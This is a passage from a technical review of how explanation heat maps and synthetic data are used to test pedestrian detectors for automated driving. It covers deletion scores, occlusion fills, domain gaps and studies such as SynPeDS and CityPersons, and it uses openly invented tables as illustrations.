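Two heat maps can differ, so researchers need a way to test them. The deletion test removes pixels in order from most to least salient and records the target response after each step. If the map marks the pixels that the detector depends on, the response should fall quickly. The score is the area under the response curve, so a lower score means a better map.

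For detectors, the test has to measure the detection of one particular person. In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) give the example of two people beside a robot arm. After the test has removed most of one person, the detector still finds the other, so a score based only on the class "person" stays high. Their version, D-Deletion, therefore counts only boxes whose IoU with the target box exceeds a set threshold. Florez-Zela instead multiplies the confidence by the IoU, as in the target response.

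The invented example below shows three deletion curves. Each score is the area under its curve divided by the range of deletion, here 30% of the pixels.

| Pixels removed | Strong detection, good map | Strong detection, poor map | Weak detection, poor map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Score | 0.267 | 0.650 | 0.125 |

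The good map scores better than the poor one for the strong detection, as it should. But the weak detection has the best score of all because its curve starts low, even though removing the first 10% of pixels reduces its response by only a quarter.

### Weak and strong detections

Florez-Zela found this problem in real data when he compared explanations for JAAD and PIE, another set of driving videos. He used the same YOLOv8s detector on both and selected 300 detected pedestrians from each set, 100 each with low, middle and high confidence relative to that set. As in the matching study, he left out people the detector missed.

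He cropped each image to three times the width and height of the person's box, so the person filled about a ninth of the crop. For every person, he made five D-RISE maps from 2,000 masks each, for a total of six million masked images. Each mask used an 8-by-8 grid, so a person spanned less than three cells in each direction. A map this coarse can separate the head from the legs, but probably not a hand from the bag it holds.

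The deletion test then blackened pixels in 25 steps. The maximum share of pixels blackened is 0.5 in the paper's text but 0.3 in its table of settings, and this affects the size of the scores. For example, if the response falls steadily from 0.70 to 0 as the test blackens the person, who fills a ninth of the crop, the score is 0.08 with a maximum of 0.5 and 0.13 with a maximum of 0.3. Comparisons between the datasets are safer if he used the same maximum for both.

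The table shows the average response to the crop before deletion and the average deletion score. The last column is the score divided by the response.

| Dataset | Confidence | Response before deletion | Deletion score | Score / response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE | Middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE | High | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD | Low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
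| JAAD | Middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD | High | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

Most of the rise in score between the low and high groups disappears when the scores are divided by the starting response. Without that division, the score more than doubles in PIE and quadruples in JAAD, so the maps appear worst for the most confident detections.

Florez-Zela's main finding is that the deletion score depends strongly on the response before deletion. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when both put the pedestrians in the same order, was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall. Comparing the raw scores of weak and strong detections is therefore misleading. Dividing the score by the response is a simple correction, but Florez-Zela found it unstable for very weak detections, where a tiny change in the response changes the ratio a lot.

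He instead sorted the people into five bins by their response before deletion and compared PIE with JAAD within each bin. In the three middle bins, which cover responses from 0.2 to 0.8, the PIE scores were higher by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048. The gaps in the lowest and highest bins were 0.005 and 0.011, and chance could explain them. Within each middle bin, the average starting response differed between the datasets by no more than 0.013, too little to produce the gaps in those bins.

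A higher score at the same starting response means that the detection lasted longer as the salient pixels disappeared. The maps may have been worse in PIE, but the people in PIE may also have been easier to recognize from what remained, for example because they were larger or less hidden. Florez-Zela looked at size and occlusion, but the groups were too small to be conclusive. He concludes only that an explanation method tested on one set of streets needs testing again on another, not that either dataset is better.

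He repeated the test with EigenCAM, which makes a heat map from the main pattern of activity in one layer without covering anything. Its average score was 0.350, compared with 0.112 for D-RISE. D-RISE has an advantage here because it makes its maps by blackening pixels, which is also how the deletion test works. EigenCAM's scores also correlated with the starting response (0.74), so the problem isn't specific to D-RISE.

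### When the patch itself changes the output

In all these tests, a detector may respond to the unusual appearance of the patch rather than to the loss of what it covers.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found strong evidence of this in image classifiers. They blackened small squares in photographs and recorded when the predicted class changed. The predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, changed quickly whether the blackened squares were the most important, the least important or random. The network often chose classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which resemble the pattern of squares. The researchers also made explanations with eight fill colours, and the highest-ranked regions agreed between colours hardly more than random choices would.

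A blurred fill looks less abrupt than a grey one. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) found that it also kept the internal representation of a partly covered image closer to that of the original, with an average score of 0.918 over ten images, against 0.740 for grey. The comparison favoured blurring, though, because the masks had been optimized for it. Blurring can also leave information in the covered area. A blur that erases a distant pedestrian may leave a nearby one visible as a dark upright shape, and a small fall in the response could then mean only that enough information remained for the detector to respond.

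An image generator can fill the gap with realistic scenery. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used one to replace seals in drone images with ice or water. A YOLOv9 detector then found no seals in 36 of 44 images. We would expect this if the detector relies on the animals, and black rectangles can't be the reason because none were used. But the paper reports no comparison with black or blurred fills on the same images, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of fill mattered. The generator was unreliable in another test, where only 20 of 44 attempts to replace seals with boats produced a convincing boat.

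Inpainting is harder to use for parts of a body. A generator that fills the space below a visible torso will probably draw legs, which restores the evidence the experimenter wanted to remove. Placing a low wall or a parked car in front of the legs would hide them realistically but would also add an object to the scene.

No fill is neutral, so it is sensible to compare several. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared fills for classifiers, from a constant colour to generated scenery. In one comparison of three explanation methods, integrated gradients came first when the fill came from random training images and last when a diffusion model generated it. They also measured how well a network recognized an image as they covered random regions of it. The fill affected recognition more than the number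 or shape of the regions or the choice of network did.

The results still depended on the network, however. One version of ResNet-50 remained confident when large areas were a constant colour, while another with the same design but simpler training did not. Training may also explain why Cascade Mask R-CNN detects people fairly well when their bodies are partly covered, since people in crowds often hide parts of one another.

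Blücher and colleagues' remedy is to run the deletion test twice, once removing the most important regions first and once the least important, and subtract one area from the other:

relevance gain = area with least important first − area with most important first

Both runs cover the same amount of the image with the same fill, and much of the effect of the images looking strange should therefore cancel out. With this measure, the ranking of explanation methods was consistent across 40 ways of covering regions. The measure would not remove the problem Florez-Zela found, because a response that starts at 0.20 leaves little room for a difference between the two areas.

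Another reply is to change the network. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the squares missing, and its predictions became much more stable. But *A matter of attitude* (2023) points out that retraining changes the network's weights, so the test no longer describes the original network. Jain and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which process an image as a set of separate squares and can leave some of them out. These networks kept their predictions much longer as squares were removed. Some detectors that use transformers can't do this. DETR, for instance, first passes the whole image through a convolutional network.

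Galdi and Giot's main comparison holds up fairly well against the objection that the patches hurt detection because they look strange. The patches over the upper and lower body had the same size and the same kind of fill, so strangeness alone could explain the difference of almost 20 percentage points only if it did much more harm at the top of the body than at the bottom. Galdi and Giot could check the effect of strangeness by placing the same patches beside each person.

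Florez-Zela's gaps between PIE and JAAD are smaller, at 0.034 to 0.048, and he used only black patches. To limit the problem, he relies on differences between the datasets instead of absolute scores. That works if black patches are equally disruptive in both datasets, but they stand out more in a bright street than in a dark one. Repeating the test with average-colour and blurred fills would show whether the gaps remain.

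## Checking synthetic findings against real images

A simulator or an image generator lets the experimenter control a scene, but a detector may respond differently to a rendered pedestrian than to a photographed one. Skin, cloth, shadows and camera noise can look slightly wrong in a rendered image. If a detector misses more simulated people in fog, the cause may be the fog itself or the way the renderer draws it. Researchers use the term domain gap for differences between synthetic and real images that change a model's behavior.

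Synthetic images differ from real ones in what they contain as well as how they look. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, trained the pixel-labelling network DeepLabv3+ on several sets of rendered street scenes and tested it on Cityscapes photographs. None of these sets brought it close to the mean IoU of 82.34% it reached when trained on Cityscapes itself. Rendering many more images with the same few objects and people didn't close the gap. The rendered scenes that gave the best results for people were also those in which people's positions best matched the photographs.

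### Matching scores and matching rankings

Synthetic and real results can agree on absolute scores, or only on which factors harm detection most. The invented figures below show the share of people a detector finds and the change from a clear view, in percentage points.

| Condition | Rendered images | Change | Photographs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 90% | | 75% | |
| Legs hidden | 84% | −6 | 71% | −4 |
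| Dense fog | 75% | −15 | 63% | −12 |
| Upper body hidden | 60% | −30 | 50% | −25 |

In every row, the share of people found is 10 to 15 points higher in the rendered images than in the real ones, but the three problems rank in the same order in both. An engineer could use that ranking to choose which training images to collect, but could not use the 75% figure to state how many people a car will miss in fog.

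Average scores can also match when the ranking of the changes differs. If the scores on the photographs were 90%, 60%, 75% and 84% from top to bottom, their average would equal that of the rendered images, but hiding the legs would be the most harmful change instead of the least.

### Twenty-one factors

In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) studied possible causes of missed pedestrians in both synthetic and real images. They took 17 factors from earlier research and added four. Eight of the 21 come from pixel brightness, such as image contrast. Four describe geometry, such as the height of a person's bounding box. The other nine, including fog, wet roads, occlusion and distance, come from annotations.

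They call a factor performance-limiting if its presence significantly reduces detection, regardless of how often the factor occurs in the training images. The second condition excludes factors, such as an unusual box shape, that a network may handle badly only because it has seen few examples.

The synthetic images came from KI Absicherung, a German research project on safe AI for automated driving. The real images came from CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for Cityscapes photographs. Bayzidi and colleagues trained six networks on the synthetic images. Four of them (Faster R-CNN, FCOS, RetinaNet and SSD300) only draw boxes, while Mask R-CNN also outlines each person and Keypoint R-CNN also locates points on the body. They then trained all but Keypoint R-CNN further on CityPersons. In both datasets, they assessed only people within 50 metres.

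Bayzidi and colleagues calculated each factor's correlation with recall. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it can be low even when a factor has a strong effect that isn't linear. If recall is 40%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 50% at five evenly spaced values of a factor, the coefficient is zero, although recall more than doubles between the first value and the second. The researchers therefore also plotted recall against each factor, added a histogram of the training data, and judged the graphs by eye.

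Boundary edge strength qualified in this way despite its low coefficient. It measures how sharply the brightness changes in a narrow band along a person's outline, so a black jacket in front of a dark wall gives a low value. The other eight factors they accepted were occlusion, distance, box height, crowdedness, edge strength in the whole image, edge strength in the background, fog and wet roads. Occlusion had the greatest effect. The trends for Mask R-CNN and Keypoint R-CNN did not differ noticeably from those for Faster R-CNN, but the three networks are closely related.

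### Where the two datasets agree

Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, describes the same experiments at greater length and rates how severely each factor affects detection. The table covers the 14 factors he could measure in both datasets.

| Factor | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, entropy, boundary edge strength, box proportions | High | High |
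| Box height | Medium | High |
| Background edge strength, distance | Medium | Medium |
| Edge strength | Low | Low |
| Contrast, contrast to background, brightness | None | None |
| Visible pixels | None | High |
| Crowdedness | Medium | None |
| Brightness of the person | Low | None |

Entropy measures how varied the brightness values in a person's box are, and crowdedness measures how much the box overlaps other people's boxes. Ten of the 14 factors have the same rating in both datasets.

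The detectors themselves also ranked in nearly the same order on both datasets, although their scores changed. Smajić calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of people found with the share of boxes that are correct. All five detectors scored lower on the photographs, with Mask R-CNN falling from 0.933 to 0.860 and SSD300 from 0.739 to 0.638. Apart from a tie for first place, their order was the same in both datasets. Ranking them by log-average miss rate gave a quite different order, with FCOS first, but that order was also the same in both datasets.

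A factor can have the same rating in synthetic and real images but opposite effects over part of its range. Distance is rated "medium" in both datasets, and in both the networks find fewer people far away. Very close to the camera, however, recall falls in the synthetic images but is at its highest in the photographs. An engineer who relied on the synthetic curve would therefore have a concern about the nearest pedestrians that the photographs don't support.

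The two accounts also draw different conclusions from the same experiments. Bayzidi and colleagues accept nine factors. Smajić accepts 16, including entropy and box proportions, which he ranks among the four most severe. He attributes the trouble with unusual box proportions at least partly to a lack of training examples, which is a reason to doubt the factor under the definition above. He accepts it anyway because the shortage is probably common to all pedestrian datasets. The ranking depends too much on judgement to settle small differences between synthetic and real images.

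### Why the match is less certain than it looks

The networks tested on photographs started from weights learned on the synthetic images, so some of the agreement may come from this shared training. Training from scratch on CityPersons would have avoided the problem, but Smajić had only 2,700 photographs for training, compared with 56,161 synthetic images. Training on photographs also changed the detectors, so the comparison doesn't test the same detector on rendered and real people.

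CityPersons has no occlusion values, so Smajić estimated them with a formula fitted to synthetic pedestrians:

occlusion = 0.114 + 0.719r + 0.199c + 0.00000351A − 0.00000908V

Here r and c are the shares of the box's rows and columns that show no part of the person, A is the area of the box, and V is the number of visible pixels. For a fully visible person who fills 2,000 pixels of a 100 by 40 pixel box, the formula gives 0.11 instead of 0. Its average error on synthetic people was 0.096. Its error on photographs is unknown because the true values are missing.

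This matters for occlusion, the study's most important factor. In the synthetic images, recall held up until occlusion reached about 0.4 and collapsed after 0.9, whereas in the photographs it fell more or less steadily. Real occlusion may work differently, but errors in the occlusion estimates could also make a sharp change look gradual, because people with the same estimated value would have different true values.

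Smajić also tested on only 500 photographs, compared with 145,518 synthetic images. Recall for the brightest people fell by over 30% in the synthetic images but hardly changed in the photographs. He still accepts brightness as a factor on the synthetic evidence, because results from 500 images are prone to noise. That is reasonable as a warning, but 500 images are then also too few to confirm a synthetic result. Seven factors could not be tested on photographs because CityPersons lacks the annotations. One of them was fog, which cut detection by more than half in the synthetic images when it was dense.

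A larger real dataset would still contain confounders, such as distant people being smaller and people in crowds hiding one another. Bayzidi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can separate such factors in a single image, and they average over the whole dataset instead. Averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't separate distance from size. The same geometry applies in a simulator and on a street, so correlations from synthetic and real images can agree perfectly even if both are attributed to the wrong factor.

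Detection was worst under a clear sky and about 5% better under a partly cloudy one. The pedestrians stand on the ground, so Smajić suspects that something else varied along with the sky. Rendering the same scenes again with only the sky changed could test this and would cost far less than repeating the experiment outdoors.

### People who should have been found

Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, test detectors trained on photographs by showing them rendered people. Their method looks for people who are easy to see but whom the detector still misses. Hagn describes the steps:

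1. Run a detector trained on rendered images on other rendered images, and record which people it finds.
2. Record ten visibility factors for each person: the position, height and width of the box, the distance, the number of visible pixels, the occlusion, and three measures of contrast.
3. Train a small neural network, the classifier, to predict from these ten values alone whether the detector finds the person.
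4. Run the detector under test on further rendered images.
5. List the people whom the classifier calls detectable and the detector misses, and look up which 3D model each one is, with its recorded pose, gender, age group, ethnicity and region.

The classifier doesn't take the image as input, so it can't account for someone kneeling or wearing a robe. It reached an F1 score of 0.93 on people held out of its training data.

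Hagn and Grau tested two detectors of the same design, one trained on CityPersons and the other on EuroCity Persons, a larger set of European street photographs. They kept a 3D person model on the list only if more than 10% of its appearances were listed. This left 23 models for the CityPersons detector and 15 for the other. Both detectors often missed a man in traditional Arabian clothing and people who were sitting or kneeling, especially children. Hagn and Grau conclude that the training photographs contain too few such people.

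The conclusion is plausible, but a miss on the list can have other causes, such as the domain gap between rendered images and photographs. A figure counts as detectable here if a network trained on the same kind of rendered image can detect it, whereas the detectors under test were trained on photographs. These detectors don't fail on rendered people in general, since they found most of the ordinary standing figures often enough to keep them off the list. But a loose robe may be harder to render convincingly than trousers, in which case both the clothing and the rendering would contribute to the miss.

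The classifier also makes mistakes. If 7% of the people it calls detectable are actually hard to see, that is 70 in every 1,000. If a detector misses those 70, plus 60 others because of its training, more than half of the listed misses have nothing to do with the training data. The 10% rule would remove the classifier's errors if they were spread evenly over the person models, but not if they were concentrated in a few.

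Some people count as missed because the detector's box doesn't match the true box closely enough. Hagn and Grau found that many people on the list had a box with an IoU between 0.25 and 0.5, so the detector had partly found them. For a woman with a luggage trolley, the true box included the trolley, but the CityPersons detector drew its box around her body. This is the reverse of the umbrella problem, and adding more photographs of trolleys wouldn't solve it unless their labels followed the same rule. Many detectors also start from template boxes with fixed proportions, which may fit a kneeling child poorly.

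An engineer could test the inference more directly by counting the sitting people and people in unusual postures in CityPersons, which labels both groups separately. The labels could also be the cause, because a detector trained only on the "pedestrian" class may learn to leave sitting people out. To settle the question, an engineer could add photographs of kneeling people to one copy of the training set, add the same number of ordinary pedestrians to another, and compare the two retrained detectors on real kneeling people.

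Hagn also reports that the miss rate has a rank correlation of 0.995 with distance, 0.993 with occlusion and −0.995 with visible pixels. These figures presumably compare bins of people, since a miss rate describes a group. They measure how consistently the miss rate rises or falls with each factor, not by how much. A steady rise from 10.0% to 10.9% would have a rank correlation of 1, and so would a steady rise from 10% to 90%. The detector was also trained and tested on rendered people, so these correlations aren't a check against real images.

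One of the contrast measures has a rank correlation of −0.953 with the miss rate, although Smajić found no effect for "contrast to background". The two studies use similar names for different measures. Hagn takes the difference between the average colour of the person and that of the surroundings. Bayzidi and colleagues take the difference between how much the brightness varies within the person and how much it varies within the background. For someone dressed all in black in front of a plain white wall, Hagn's measure is close to its maximum and theirs is close to zero. The finding of no effect therefore doesn't show that detectors ignore how well a person stands out.

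### SynPeDS

The KI Absicherung project also produced SynPeDS, a synthetic pedestrian dataset for testing detectors and other perception networks. Three partners rendered the images. Mackevision used the game engine Unreal, which draws images in real time. BIT-TS and Intel used physically based renderers, Blender and OSPRay, which calculate how light travels through the scene.

The partners delivered the dataset in nine tranches and kept adding properties. The fourth tranche added a record of which 3D models appear, the fifth added occlusion and body pose, and the sixth added wet roads, sun glare and different camera settings. The seventh added fog, and the eighth added night scenes with artificial light. The labels include boxes, pixel classes, body parts and depth. Hagn warns that the recorded properties vary strongly between tranches and are very limited in the first three.

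With three renderers, an experimenter can compare results across them before taking any photographs. If a dark coat lowers the detector's response in Unreal images but not in images from the other two, Unreal's rendering is a likely cause. The partners built their systems independently, and some of their labels and records differ, so the experimenter must first account for the differences between systems.

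The dataset also shows how a scene's layout can affect a result. Hagn found that nearly all the people in the third tranche stood along two narrow lines, because its makers had placed people on pavements and none on the road. A segmentation network trained on this tranche later labelled the road beneath a pedestrian as pavement, an error that more realistic skin or lighting would not have prevented.

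### Changing only the face

In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) produced many pedestrians from one 3D model by changing the face. They trained an image generator on flat pictures of facial skin and wrapped its output around the model's head. They placed the figures in rendered street scenes and trained the YOLOv7 detector on different mixtures of these scenes and real photographs. They tested the detector on photographs from two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K.

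The table gives the mean average precision for pedestrians when the real training and test images came from the same set.

| Real images | Real only | 6,000 synthetic added to 6,000 real | Half the real images replaced by synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 88.0% | 91.7% | 45.1% |
| BDD100K | 67.3% | 70.0% | 54.9% |

The last BDD100K figure comes from a test with 8,000 training images in total, for which real images alone gave 68.7%.

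Adding synthetic images helped on both sets, but it also doubled the number of training images. When the total stayed the same, the synthetic images did much worse than the real ones they replaced. Bhowmick and colleagues still attribute the gains to diversity and not to size alone, because replacing half the images raised the score from 49.0% to 50.8% for detectors trained on BDD100K and tested on KITTI. But in their main experiment, a detector trained on only 6,000 BDD100K images scored 64.1% on KITTI. The 1.8-point gain is weak evidence because two similar training runs differed by 15 points.

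None of the training sets used a single face throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the faces from that of the rendered streets, poses and lighting. Bhowmick and colleagues used real images to check the value of the synthetic images for training, but not to check how a trained detector responds to a changed face. The detector's response may well change little, since the whole head of a pedestrian 100 pixels tall is only about 12 pixels high.

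### Repeating a few edits on real images

Photographing every combination that a simulator can render would be impractical, but a handful of edits is enough for a useful check. The experimenter chooses some edits that had a strong effect in the rendered images and some that had almost none, because missing a real effect matters as much as producing a false one. A camera on a tripod can record the same person with and without an umbrella. Children and adults can stand on the same marked spots to test the gap between small and large figures found in CARLA. Tests of clothing at night are safer with a dummy on a test track.

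The same detector, with the same weights, has to process both the synthetic and the real images. If the detector changes along with the images and the sign of an effect differs between them, the difference may have nothing to do with rendering. In one of Hagn's experiments, a little added noise improved the results of a network trained on Cityscapes and of another trained on rendered scenes, but harmed those of a third trained on a different set of photographs.

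The invented table below shows average changes in the target response, after subtracting the effect of a null edit in each kind of image.

| Edit | Rendered | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Lower body hidden | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| Umbrella opened | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Dark coat instead of a light one | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Reflective strips added at night | −0.02 | −0.25 |

All four effects have the same sign in the real images as in the rendered ones. For the first three edits, the real effects are 60 to 75% of the rendered ones and come in the same order, so the rendered images are a fair guide to which of the three matters most, though they exaggerate the harm. The strips have the smallest effect of the four in the rendered images but the largest in the real ones. A renderer that doesn't reproduce how the strips reflect headlight beams, or how a camera responds to the glare, could easily miss their effect.

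A single edit causes all of the disagreement between the two columns, yet it is enough to make their rank correlation −0.2, which on its own would suggest that the renderer is useless. With so few edits, it is better to list the effects than to summarize them in one coefficient.

With too few real scenes, the test can't reliably rank effects of similar size. If an effect varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.15, its average over 25 scenes has a standard error of 0.03. In the real images, the effects of the umbrella and the hidden lower body differ by only 0.05, which could be due to chance. With 100 scenes, the standard error would fall to 0.015, and a difference of that size would probably not be due to chance.

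When an effect found in synthetic images does not appear in real photographs, the experimenter can look for the reason by rebuilding a photographed scene in the simulator, with the same camera position, lighting and clothes. If the rebuilt scene reproduces the result from the photographs, the original simulation probably had the wrong content, such as incorrect distances or background. If it does not, the experimenter can next change the materials, the light or the simulated camera, one at a time.
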